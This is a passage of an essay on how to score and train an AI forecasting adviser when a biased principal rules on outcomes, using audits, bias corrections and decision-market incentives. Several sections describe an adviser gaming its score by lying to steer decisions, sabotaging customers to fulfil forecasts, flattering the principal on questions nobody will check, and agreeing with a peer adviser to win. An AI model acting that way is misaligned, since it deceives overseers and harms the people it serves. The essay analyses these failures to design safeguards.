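Suppose the company has to choose between an honest adviser that always says 40% and another that always says 60%. On correct rulings, their Brier scores average 0.24 and 0.28. The standard error of the 0.04 difference is about 0.006 with 1,000 questions and 0.02 with 100. Even with 100 questions, the honest adviser scores better about 97% of the time. But if the company had only 100 customers and audited ten, the honest adviser would win 63% of the time, tie 20% of the time and lose 17% of the time. A small company therefore needs to audit a larger share of its questions or combine several years of rulings. It needs even more rulings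 if its customers' decisions are linked, as they would be in a recession.

Ye and colleagues tested their forecasting model on 230 events. Its Brier score was 0.626 (95% confidence interval 0.574 to 0.677), on a version of the scale that runs from 0 to 2. Training had improved the score by 0.105. With a tenth as many events, the interval would extend about 0.16 either side of the score, which is more than the improvement from training.

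Ye and colleagues' training method also offers a way to get more out of each ruling. They had the model forecast each event on several dates and scored every forecast against the same outcome, which turned 1,028 events into 3,965 training tasks. This model scored 0.626, compared with 0.668 for one trained on a single date per event. A company could likewise ask for a new forecast every month and use one audited ruling to score them all. Twelve forecasts about one customer are still much weaker evidence than forecasts about twelve customers. Ye and colleagues allow for this by grouping forecasts by event when calculating confidence intervals.

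### Drawing the sample

The adviser mustn't be able to predict which questions the accountant will get. If he always took the largest contracts, the adviser's forecasts about small customers would never affect its score, so training would not reward their accuracy.

Liu, Gordon and colleagues (2020) had this problem in *Replication Markets*, when they asked traders to forecast whether social science findings would hold up if other researchers repeated the studies. The US defence research agency DARPA wanted confidence scores for about 3,000 publications, but researchers could check only about 250. Traders who guessed which studies would be checked had a reason to concentrate on them. If the forecasts influenced the selection, traders could also steer it towards the studies where they stood to win most.

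Their solution is to give every study some chance of selection and divide each payoff by that chance. A company that wants to audit large contracts more often could audit half of them and 5% of the small ones, then multiply the scores by 2 and 20 respectively, so that every question has the same weight on average. This makes the total noisier, because each small contract in the sample counts ten times as much as a large one. The method can't cover questions that no outsider could ever rule on, because they have no chance of selection.

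The draw also mustn't depend on the outcome or on the chief executive's ruling. Suppose the company sends the accountant only the questions the chief executive ruled yes, since that is where her bias shows. About 602 questions qualify, of which 392 are real renewals. If only these questions count toward the score, the best forecast is 392/602, or 65%, which is worse than with no audit. The company could instead correct her yes rulings and keep her no rulings in the score. That would bring the best forecast to 39%, but the accountant would have to rule on all 602 questions.

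Medical researchers call this partial verification bias. Doctors usually recommend a biopsy for prostate cancer only to men whose blood test result is above a threshold, so they learn little about the cancers the test misses. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* reports simulations in which the usual corrections for this bias performed poorly when the test missed few cases. Pavlou and colleagues describe a study of lung scans for blood clots in which only 57 of the 131 patients with normal or nearly normal scans had the definitive test. A company could cause the same problem by replacing a question whenever the accountant can't find the paperwork, because paperwork may be missing more often for customers who left.

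A safe procedure has five steps:

1. The adviser forecasts every question, and the company stores the forecasts.
2. After the deadline, the chief executive rules on every question or proposes to void it.
3. Someone she doesn't control draws the sample from the full list, including the questions she wants to void.
4. The accountant rules on the sample without seeing her rulings or the forecasts.
5. The company scores the adviser on the accountant's rulings alone.

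### Double resolution and the sign test

The chief executive rules before the draw, so the company gets two separate rulings on every audited question. The company can use this *double resolution* to check her rulings for bias.

Suppose the company has 200 such questions after two years. The two resolvers disagree on 30 of them, and the chief executive gave the answer she wanted in 26 of those. This is less leniency than in the earlier example, which would produce about 44 disagreements.

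If the disagreements had nothing to do with her wishes, each would be as likely to favour her as not, like a coin toss. The *sign test* gives the probability of getting at least 26 heads in 30 tosses. There are 27,405 ways to get exactly 26 heads, 4,060 ways to get 27, 435 to get 28, 30 to get 29 and 1 to get 30, for a total of 31,931 out of 2³⁰ (about 1.07 billion) possible sequences. The probability is therefore about 3 in 100,000, which makes chance a very poor explanation for her record.

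The coin-toss assumption is reasonable if both resolvers make random mistakes at the same rate. But if the accountant never makes mistakes and only 40% of the events happen, the chief executive has more failures to misread than successes. If she always hoped for a yes, her random mistakes would favour her 60% of the time. The probability of at least 26 out of 30 favouring her would rise to about 1.5 in 1,000, which is still low enough to take the result seriously.

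The number of disagreements is much weaker evidence of bias than their direction. *Setting the standard* compared the judgments of local doctors and central reviewers in 39 cancer trials. They disagreed about whether the cancer had progressed in 17.7% of 20,908 cases, and the rate was nearly the same whether or not the doctors knew which treatment the patient was getting. A rate of 30 disagreements in 200 (15%) would therefore be unremarkable if they were split evenly between the two directions.

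Before anyone knows the result, someone has to record which answer the principal wants, because the principal's preference isn't always obvious. *Value of central review of RECIST v1.1 outcomes* discusses a stomach cancer trial that let patients switch treatment once their disease had progressed. A doctor who suspected that a patient was on the placebo therefore had a reason to report progression early. A chief executive who wants to close a division might hope that its sales forecast fails.

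The sign test shows whether there is a bias, but not how large it is. Here the net shift is (26 − 4)/200, or 11 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 6 to 16. A real bias can be small. *Survival Assessment by Central Review vs. Local Investigator in Metastatic Melanoma* found an average difference of only 8% between the treatment effects reported by local doctors and central reviewers, although some leniency cancels out when a trial compares groups. *Local Investigators Significantly Overestimate Overall Response Rates* found that in trials without a comparison group, local doctors reported significantly more successes than blinded reviewers did.

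The test needs enough disagreements to detect bias. Four disagreements would all favour the principal by chance one time in 16, and five would do so one time in 32. At a disagreement rate of 15%, a company would need about 33 double rulings to expect even five disagreements, so an unremarkable result from a small audit doesn't show that she is unbiased.

### What the sign test can't detect

Both resolvers answer the same questions under the same criteria, so if the chief executive asks only about her safest customers, or sets a target that nobody could miss, the accountant will agree with her and the test will show no bias. To detect this, the company has to compare her questions with a full list of contracts or projects.

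The test also misses any bias the two resolvers share. If the accountant relies on the sales team's notes, he will repeat their mistakes. The draw comes after the chief executive's rulings because, if she knew which questions the accountant would get, she could rule strictly on those and leniently on the rest.

The prospect of an audit may make the chief executive more careful. *Manipulation and Peer Mechanisms* (2022), a survey of schemes in which people judge one another, notes that even the possibility of an audit can discourage false reports. It also describes auditing cases where two reports conflict. A company could have a language model other than the adviser rule on every question, then send the accountant those on which the model and the chief executive disagree. This finds mistakes with little effort, but the company should keep these cases separate from the random sample it uses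 for scoring.

### Correcting for a known bias

If the company knew what fraction of successes (*a*) and of failures (*b*) the chief executive records as a yes, it could use all 1,000 of her rulings. Solving the leniency formula, q = b + (a − b)p, for the true probability gives

p = (q − b)/(a − b).

If *a* is 0.98 and *b* is 0.35, an adviser's forecast of 60.2% becomes (0.602 − 0.35)/(0.98 − 0.35), or 40%. Epidemiologists call this formula the Rogan–Gladen estimator and use it to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language models that grade other models' answers.

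The company can also correct the score itself, so that the adviser learns to say 40% in the first place. Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, borrowed a method from research on training models with mislabelled data. For the Brier score, the corrected penalty is

[(1 − b)(1 − f)² − (1 − a)f²]/(a − b) if she rules yes, and

[af² − b(1 − f)²]/(a − b) if she rules no.

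On average, this equals the Brier score the adviser would have received from correct rulings.

| Score and forecast | Penalty if she rules yes | Penalty if she rules no | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary score, forecast of 40% | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Ordinary score, forecast of 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Corrected score, forecast of 40% | 0.37 | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Corrected score, forecast of 60% | 0.15 | 0.47 | 0.28 |

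The correction works mainly by giving more weight to her "no" rulings, which are nearly always right. It makes individual scores noisier, so the company needs about 2.5 times as many questions for the same precision, but giving up nine-tenths of the data would require far more. The noise grows quickly as *a* and *b* get closer together, and if they are equal, her rulings contain no information and the formula divides by zero.

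### When the correction fails

The company rarely knows *a* and *b*. If it believed *b* was 0.2 when the true value was 0.35, it would correct 60.2% to 52% and leave more than half of the bias.

Liu and Chen propose estimating the error rates without knowing any true answers. Their method uses how often one, two and three people say yes to the same question, and it requires knowing only whether more than half of the events happen. Liu and colleagues used a version of it to award monthly prizes in their replication project, long before any results were available. But the method assumes that people's mistakes are unrelated once the true answer is fixed. If three department heads all count the same friendly customers as renewals, the method can count their shared bias as accuracy.

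A bias can also change. Suppose a new board makes the chief executive stricter, and *b* falls from 0.35 to 0.10. The best forecast of her rulings is now 45%, which is fairly close to the truth, but the old correction lowers it to 16%. If she knows about the correction, she may become more lenient to offset it.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that this happens with AI judges too. When he compared two language models' answers to biology questions, one judge's *a* − *b* was 0.09 for one model and 0.38 for the other. A correction that used the same error rates for both models ranked the worse one ahead with high confidence. In his simulations, such a correction could be less accurate than no correction. He recommends reporting *a* − *b* for each model and checking that the values are similar before applying the same correction to both.

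The error rates may also differ from question to question. Suppose the chief executive counts 60% of failures as renewals when she knows the customer well and 10% when she doesn't. If the two groups of customers are the same size, the average is still 35%, but the standard correction gives a forecast of 64% for the first group and 16% for the second, although every customer has a 40% chance of renewing. *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise* (2021), which examines this problem in machine learning, describes a correction that works if the error rates for each case are known, but a company is even less likely to have those.

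The correction can't fix loyalty to the forecast at all. In the earlier example, a forecast of 100% always got a yes. Suppose the company measured her error rates on forecasts of 40% and found that *a* is 1 and *b* is 0.4. The corrected penalty for a forecast of 100% and a yes ruling is still zero, so the adviser does best by always forecasting 100%.

### Getting some use from the other rulings

The company can still use the 900 unaudited rulings without assuming that her error rates are constant. The method is *prediction-powered inference*, which *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) introduced for combining a few reliable measurements with many easily obtained predictions.

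Suppose she records 60% of the 900 unaudited customers as renewed. Among the 100 audited customers, she records 61% and the accountant records 41%. Her rulings are therefore 20 points too high in the sample, and subtracting 20 from 60 gives an estimate of 40%. The company can also reduce the weight it gives to her rulings. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate remains unbiased for any fixed weight, even if the cheap labels (here, her rulings) are biased.

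*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives formulas for the precision of each method. With the chief executive's error rates, the estimated renewal rate has a standard error of 4.9 points if the company uses only the 100 audited rulings. Prediction-powered inference with the best weight reduces this to 3.9 points, about what the company would get from 156 audited rulings alone. The Rogan–Gladen correction, with error rates estimated from the same 100 questions, gives a standard error of 6.6 points, so the company would do better to ignore the chief executive's rulings than to correct them this way. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for choosing how many reliable rulings to collect.

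The same subtraction corrects an adviser's average Brier score, even if the principal tends to rule in the forecast's favor. The audited sample measures how far her rulings distort the score for that adviser's forecasts, so each adviser needs its own comparison. The method corrects only the average and can't show which of the 900 rulings are wrong, so the company shouldn't train on individual rulings as if they were correct.

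### Warning signs in the records

Some biases show up in the records before the company has enough double rulings for a sign test. Suppose the chief executive voids 20 questions, and the accountant finds that 18 would have been failures. If 60% of all questions fail, a fair void rule would produce at least 18 failures out of 20 only about 4 times in 1,000.

Rulings that follow the forecast are harder to interpret. Suppose the accountant ruled no on 120 questions, and the chief executive ruled yes on 20 of the 60 with high forecasts and 6 of the 60 with low ones. The forecasts may have biased her, but customers with high forecasts may also include more near misses, which anyone might misjudge. The company can ask another person who hasn't seen the forecasts to rule on the same 120 questions. If that person's rulings show the same pattern, the forecasts probably didn't cause it.

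A company that runs seven unrelated checks, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, has a 30% chance of at least one false alarm even if every ruling is fair. One warning sign is therefore a reason to audit more questions before accusing anyone.

| Warning sign | How to check | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The principal voids more failures than successes | Have the independent resolver rule on the void questions as if they counted | Restore the questions that don't meet the written grounds for voiding, and take away her power to void |
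| Clarifications come late and help her | Record the date of each one, who knew the result by then, and which answer it favoured | Disregard any made after the result was known, and rule on the original wording |
| Her rulings follow the forecast | Among questions the independent resolver ruled no, compare her yes rulings after high and low forecasts | Hide the forecasts from whoever rules, and keep her rulings out of the training data |
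| Her yes rulings arrive before her no rulings | Compare the delays, and count the questions still open after the ruling date | Send overdue questions to the independent resolver, and release all rulings for training together |
| The adviser looks well calibrated only on her rulings | Compare its forecasts with both sets of rulings on the audited questions | Retrain it on the independent rulings |
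| The adviser is too optimistic about events she wants and too pessimistic about events she fears | Compare its forecasts with the independent rulings for each group | Retrain it on audited questions of both kinds, and look for the same pattern in her rulings |
| The independent resolver almost never disagrees with her | Have a second outsider rule on some of the same questions from the original documents | Review who appoints and pays the resolver, and who supplies the evidence |

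## Advice that changes the outcome, and outcomes only the principal can see

An adviser can learn the wrong lesson even from an honest accountant with clear criteria and complete records if the chief executive acts on a forecast before the accountant rules on it. Suppose the adviser warns her that a large customer has only a 20% chance of renewing. She visits the customer, sends two engineers to fix its complaints, and persuades it to renew. The accountant correctly records a renewal, so the adviser gets a poor Brier score of 0.64 for a sound warning.

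### Warnings that work look wrong

Suppose she steps in whenever the forecast is below 50%, and doing so raises the customer's chance of renewing from 20% to 70%. Then no forecast can be accurate. If the adviser forecasts less than 50%, the chance becomes 70%, and if it forecasts 50% or more, the chance stays at 20%.

The 20% warning has an expected score of 0.46. The adviser gets the best available score, 0.25, by saying exactly 50%. But at 50% the principal does nothing, and the customer leaves four times out of five. Training on her rulings would therefore remove the warning that saved the customer, even if the rulings were honest.

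Hospitals have the same problem with software that predicts which patients will get worse. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of a model that warns of a dangerous fall in blood pressure within six hours. Doctors respond with fluids and hydrocortisone, the patient's blood pressure holds, and the model seems to have overestimated the risk.

Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated how large this illusion can get. When the model's alerts raised the proportion of patients treated by 16 percentage points, the share of true cases it appeared to catch was about 40% too low, and the share of its alerts that appeared correct was about 65% too low, even though its real accuracy never changed. A hospital that took those figures at face value might scrap a model that looked inaccurate only because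 it was working.

Acting on a prediction can also make it come true. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* examines medical models that keep scoring well even though acting on them does harm. If the chief executive reads 20% as a reason to move her best account manager elsewhere, the neglected customer leaves and the forecast looks accurate. A good score is therefore weak evidence that the advice helped. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) says that people who ask about future risks want answers that become "self-negating prophecies".

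Ansari and colleagues correct for this by estimating how many bad outcomes the alerts prevented. The company could do something similar. Suppose 60 of 100 customers with low forecasts renewed, and the chief executive had visited 80 of the 100 because of the forecasts. If a visit raises the chance of renewal by 50 percentage points, her visits added about 40 renewals. Only about 20 of the 100 would have renewed without them, so a forecast of 20% was right on average.

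To make this correction, the company has to know how much a visit helps. If she visits only the customers she thinks she can save, comparing them with the customers she doesn't visit will exaggerate the effect. Ansari and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can fully test the assumption that there are no such hidden differences. Their method also corrects only the overall figures, so it can't correct the individual rulings that developers would use to train the adviser.

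### Scoring only the forecasts nobody reads

A company can avoid the estimate by hiding some forecasts. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes a design for an AI system that only answers questions. In a small, random share of cases, nobody sees the answer, and an automatic process later scores it against what happened. People read the other answers, but those earn no score. Since an answer that nobody reads can't affect the outcome, the system scores best by giving its most accurate prediction.

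The company's software could withhold one forecast in ten from everyone until the accountant has ruled. The chief executive must not then put the same question to a second adviser, because the first adviser would have to predict how she would react to the second one's answer.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design by training a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people could read a prediction, the company earned 70% of what it would otherwise have earned, plus 60% of the predicted figure. The network's errors fell to zero on the predictions people couldn't read, but it stayed wrong about the ones they could. For a company that would otherwise have earned 6, it learned to predict 6. The company earned 7.8 when people read that prediction, whereas a prediction of 10.5 would have come true.

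*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) objects to asking what would happen if nobody read the answer. The person asking knows she will read it, so the answer describes the wrong world. The objection is good when the chief executive is deciding how many support staff to hire, because she needs to know how many customers will renew after she has done her best to keep them. It is much weaker for a warning, because she then wants to know what will happen if nobody warns her, so that she can prevent it.

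Asking for a forecast that stays accurate after people read it has its own problem, because several forecasts may qualify. In Oesterheld and colleagues' bank-run example, a newspaper's forecast of a run is accurate at 10%, 60% or 90%, since readers react differently to each. Whoever picks one is partly deciding whether the bank survives. The Brier score is a poor guide to that choice. With the formula in their example, the best-scoring forecast is 100%, which makes a run about 95% likely and has an expected score of 0.054 (lower is better). The best-scoring forecast that leaves the bank fairly safe is about 3%, with an expected score of 0.078.

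Hiding forecasts can also do harm. Ansari and colleagues point out that once doctors rely on a model, withholding its output for randomly chosen patients may put those patients at risk. A company that hides a tenth of its warnings will lose some customers it could have kept. It might accept that loss for small contracts but not for its largest one.

### Forecasts for each option

The chief executive often wants to know what will happen under each of her options. She can ask for *conditional forecasts*, which give the probability of an outcome if she takes each option. Each forecast already specifies what she does, so her reaction no longer complicates it.

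Suppose a customer is unhappy about both the price and the software. If the principal offers a discount, the customer has a 50% chance of renewing. If she offers free engineering help instead, the chance is 25%. She asks the adviser for both probabilities, picks the option with the higher one, and waits for the accountant's ruling.

If she offers the discount, nobody will learn whether engineering help would have worked. The obvious way to score the adviser is to score only the forecast for the discount and void the other. The economist Robin Hanson suggested this rule when he proposed decision markets, in which traders forecast the results of each option before someone chooses between them.

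Othman and Sandholm showed in 2010 that the rule can reward an adviser for steering the decision. Their example used the same probabilities as this one. If the adviser is honest, the chief executive offers the discount, and the adviser's expected Brier score is 0.25. If it claims that the discount has only a 20% chance, she offers engineering help instead, and its honest forecast of 25% for that option has an expected score of 0.19. The adviser gets a better score because engineering help has a more predictable result, although the customer is now half as likely to renew. The accountant can't check the false forecast against an outcome, because the chief executive never offered the discount.

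### Choosing at random

Chen, Kash and colleagues, in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, show how to restore the incentive to be honest. The principal gives every option some chance of being chosen, draws one at random, and divides the score by the chance that option had. If she offers the discount 95% of the time and engineering help 5% of the time, the score is multiplied by 1/0.95, or about 1.05, when the discount is drawn, and by 1/0.05, or 20, when engineering help is drawn.

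To see why this works, let *d* be the chance that she takes an option and *E* the expected Brier score of the adviser's forecast for it. That option contributes

d × (1/d) × E = E

to the adviser's expected score. The chance of taking the option cancels out, so the adviser can't gain by changing it. All it can do is lower each *E*, and it does that by stating the true probability for every option.

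| Adviser's forecasts | Option the principal favours | Expected score, chosen option only | Expected score, random choice with weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discount 50%, engineering help 25% (honest) | Discount | 0.25 | 0.25 + 0.19 = 0.44 |
| Discount 20%, engineering help 25% | Engineering help | 0.19 | 0.34 + 0.19 = 0.53 |

Under the weighted rule, the lie makes the adviser's score worse by 0.09, the square of the 30-point misstatement. Chen and colleagues also prove that every option must have some chance of being chosen. If she would never offer engineering help, two advisers who disagreed only about engineering help would expect the same score from any given report, so no scoring rule could reward both for being honest.

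*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) compares the principal to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question on each exam. Students will prepare for every question if the assistant might grade any of them and gives more weight to the ones she rarely picks. The random audit of renewals uses the same arithmetic, but it takes only an accountant's time, whereas the chief executive has to take an option to test it.

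For small, repeated decisions, she might agree to that. With 100 customers like this one, she would offer engineering help to about five and lose an average of 1.25 renewals. But she won't follow a random draw that selects a company reorganisation she expects to fail, and her board shouldn't let her. Chen and colleagues call it "simply not credible behavior" for a manager to risk hiring the slower of two software developers. The adviser's incentive depends on that credibility. If it expects her to ignore any draw she dislikes, it is again being scored only on the option she prefers.

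She could make the chance of choosing a bad option very small, but the scores would be extremely noisy. If that chance is 5% and a customer renews after receiving engineering help, the adviser's honest forecast of 25% gets a penalty of 0.56 times a weight of 20, or about 11, which is as much as it would expect from more than 40 discounts combined. At 0.1%, she would test the option about once in 1,000 decisions, and the weight would be 1,000.

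### Ways to avoid the gamble

The company could score two advisers against each other. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) defines each adviser's score as its own accuracy minus the other's. Steering the chief executive towards a predictable option then raises both advisers' accuracy equally, so neither's score improves.

In Hudson's main version, the principal believes the more favourable forecast for each option and then takes the best option. Suppose both advisers say 20% for the discount, and she is about to offer engineering help. If one switches to the honest 50%, she offers the discount instead, and that adviser beats its rival by 0.09. So both advisers have a reason to be honest about the best option, and she never has to take a worse one on purpose.

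Hudson also trained models in a small artificial environment with eight possible actions. Without competition, the models became more accurate about whichever action the principal took, because they influenced the choice, but less accurate about the actions overall. With competition, both their accuracy and the principal's results kept improving. The theory assumes that both advisers know the true probabilities. Real advisers won't, although the experiments did include models that disagreed. Competition also doesn't correct for a biased resolver, so if the chief executive rules on the renewals herself, the adviser who best predicts her leniency will win.

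She could instead ask for a recommendation and reward the adviser when the result is good. Chen and colleagues show that this can get a single expert to name the option the principal would prefer, without any random choice. An adviser that earns 1 point for each renewal will recommend the discount, because it expects 0.5 points from that and 0.25 from engineering help. But she no longer gets honest probabilities, and the adviser now gains from every yes ruling, just as she does. If it also helps write the summary of what happened, both will gain from any mistake in the summary that leads to a yes ruling.

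*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) proposes scoring forecasts of an observable proxy for each option's result. For example, the adviser could forecast what the customer will say in a survey about each of two offers, and the company could score both forecasts whichever offer it made. This works only as well as the proxy predicts the actual result, and customers don't always do what they say they will.

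Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest a way to use chance in choosing research projects that requires a smaller sacrifice from the principal. She funds the project the adviser recommends and another drawn at random, then rewards the adviser according to how much better the recommended project did. She spends extra money but can still fund her favourite project. They would even let her judge the difference subjectively, which would be unwise if she wants the recommended project to do better.

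### When employees can make a forecast come true

People who work on a project can change its result as well as predict it. *Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2013) reports that Google, Ford and Koch Industries have run internal prediction markets. Suppose the company with the billing software lets its engineers bet on whether the software will ship by 30 June. An engineer who has bet against it can make money by delaying a bug fix.

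*Outcome Manipulation in Corporate Prediction Markets* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2007) models this situation mathematically. In the model, optimists buy shares in a project's success and then work to bring it about, while pessimists bet on failure and work against the project. Both sides spend effort, and much of it is wasted because they are working against each other.

The two sides don't usually cancel out. In a version with two equally cautious traders, the traders help the project on balance when the market's estimate of its chance of success is below 50%, and harm it when the estimate is above 50%. This is because the same effort changes a probability more when it is near 50%. An effort that raises a 50% chance to 62% would raise a 10% chance only to about 15%. When success looks unlikely, the optimist's estimate is closer to 50% than the pessimist's, so he expects his effort to make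 more difference and puts in more.

This result is theoretical, and Ottaviani and Sørensen leave it to others to measure how much manipulation happens in real companies. Their model also assumes that traders ignore any effect they have on the market price. But no resolver can fix the problem it identifies, because if the engineers sabotage the release, the software really does ship late and an honest resolver would rule "no".

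An AI adviser can be in the engineers' position without placing a bet. Many companies could have the same system forecast renewals and write to customers. If it has forecast a 20% chance of renewal and its training rewards accuracy, a careless reply to the customer's complaint would improve its expected score by making renewal less likely. The safest arrangement is to keep the forecasting system away from the work it forecasts. If that isn't possible, the developers shouldn't use the forecasting score to train how it handles customers.

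The chief executive can also make forecasts come true or untrue. After telling investors that the software has a 90% chance of shipping on time, she may move engineers from other projects to make sure that it does. She would be correct to rule that it shipped on time, but that outcome would depend partly on her determination to avoid embarrassment. The company can at least record such changes, so that developers don't assume the project would have shipped on time without them.

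### Outcomes only the principal can see

Sometimes the principal does not act on the advice and the criteria are clear, but no outsider can see the outcome. It may be a secret that is documented somewhere, such as whether a rival has privately agreed to a merger. Or it may be the principal's own satisfaction, such as whether a chief executive will be glad in a year that she reorganised, which only she can observe.

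A *cleared resolver* is someone the company allows to see the secret, such as an outside lawyer bound to confidentiality. He can read the merger documents and rule on them like any other arbiter. The main weakness is that the principal often controls who gets and keeps access, so the few people who qualify may depend on her. Nobody without access can check his rulings. The board can reduce the problem by clearing two people and choosing between them by lot. Clearance doesn't help when the outcome is a private feeling, such as whether the principal is glad.

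The company can also use *sealed records*. On the ruling date, the chief executive and her staff deposit the documents and her ruling with a third party, who opens them several years later. The seal prevents her from rewriting the record after she learns how events turned out. It doesn't guarantee that the record was honest or complete when she wrote it, and the third party may open the ruling after the company has replaced the adviser.

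The opening date has to be the same for successes and failures. A completed merger becomes public within months, whereas failed talks may stay secret forever. Opening a larger share of the successes than of the failures would inflate the adviser's forecasts, just as voiding failures does.

Sealing can help somewhat when the outcome is her own satisfaction. She could rate the reorganisation privately on a fixed date, without seeing the forecast again, and let only the adviser's developers read the rating. She would then have no board or investors to impress, though she might still be fooling herself. It is often better to forecast something she will do. For example, everyone can see whether she extends the regional teams to another department, and doing so would cost her money if she were only pretending to be pleased.

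### Scoring reports against each other

When no true answer is available, *peer prediction* scores people's reports against one another instead of against a ruling. This is possible because evidence about the truth is also evidence about what other observers will have seen. *Designing Markets for Prediction* (Chen and Pennock, 2010) surveys the method alongside prediction markets.

Suppose a company wants to know whether a confidential partnership is working, and two advisers see separate sets of evidence. If the partnership is working, each set has an 80% chance of looking favourable. If it isn't, the chance is 30%. Before anyone looks, the two possibilities are equally likely. An adviser whose own evidence looks favourable should estimate a 66% chance that the other's does too. If its own evidence looks unfavourable, it should estimate a 41% chance that the other's looks favourable.

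The company therefore treats a report of "favourable" as a 66% forecast that the other adviser will report "favourable" too, and a report of "unfavourable" as a 41% forecast that the other will report "favourable". It scores each forecast against the other adviser's report. If the other adviser is honest, an adviser with favourable evidence has an expected Brier score of 0.22 for telling the truth and 0.29 for lying. The company can score both advisers without anybody knowing whether the partnership is working.

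The main weakness is that the company rewards the advisers for agreeing even when they are wrong. If both always say "favourable", each scores (0.66 − 1)², or about 0.11, which is better than they can score by reporting honestly. They can also make the same error without conspiring. Two copies of one model will tend to misread evidence in the same way, and two different models may both rely on optimistic memos from the chief executive's office. Arbiters whom a market pays for matching reports have the same incentive to agree.

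More elaborate designs score early forecasters against a final one who has seen all the earlier forecasts. Reporting honestly can then be each forecaster's best strategy if they expect the others to be honest too. But if every forecaster has read the same memos, the last one knows no more than the others about what the memos left out. Peer prediction is therefore most useful where observers have separate evidence and at least some of their reports can later be checked against the facts. It is least useful for judging the chief executive's satisfaction, because everyone else would be guessing how she feels.

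### Questions the adviser knows nobody will check

A random audit can't check predictions about questions that no outsider can ever resolve, just as it can't check predictions about an option the principal would never take.

Suppose a company trains its adviser on 900 renewal questions judged by an accountant and 100 private questions judged by the chief executive, who rules as leniently as before. Each event has a 40% chance of happening. Because the penalties on the two groups are added together, the adviser minimizes its total penalty by saying 40% on the renewals and 60% on the private questions. Auditing the renewals more thoroughly wouldn't change this, because the chief executive's rulings on the private questions would still reward 60%.

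The adviser can treat the two groups differently just by learning that words like "confidential" or "will I be happy with" go with a different kind of reward. The company's audits might then all show excellent calibration while the chief executive gets flattering answers to her most personal and secret questions, which may include the ones that matter most to her.

Leaving her private rulings out of the training data removes the direct reward for flattery. How the adviser then answers private questions depends on what carries over from the rest of its training. That training may have rewarded accurate forecasts of renewals, but it may also have rewarded answers that users liked, as ordinary chatbot training does.

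In the shopping experiment by Liang and colleagues, a model trained on ratings given after the outcome also became slightly less sycophantic on a separate test, which is encouraging. But the experiment didn't compare questions where the model could predict that someone would check its answer with questions where it couldn't. Armstrong and O'Rourke's network gave the same predictions whether or not people would read them, because its only input was the company's name and it couldn't tell the cases apart. An adviser that reads the chief executive's correspondence can often tell them apart. Hudson lists the related risk that a model trained only on past events may start to steer outcomes once it can detect that its forecasts influence them. It remains unclear whether candour on checked questions carries over to questions that an adviser can identify as uncheckable.

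A company can test its adviser by disguising some checkable questions as private ones. It might ask how likely each of 200 customers is to renew, present half of the questions as confidential matters that only the chief executive will ever judge, and have the accountant check all 200 outcomes. Suppose about 40 of the 100 customers in each group renew. If the adviser's forecasts average 40% on the ordinary questions and 55% on the disguised ones, it is less candid when it expects no check. Merger talks and other secrets that later become public can provide the same comparison without any disguise.

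A test that finds no gap is reassuring but not conclusive. The adviser may recognise the disguised questions, since one renewal looks much like another. The test also can't include questions about the chief executive's feelings, because the accountant can't rule on those.
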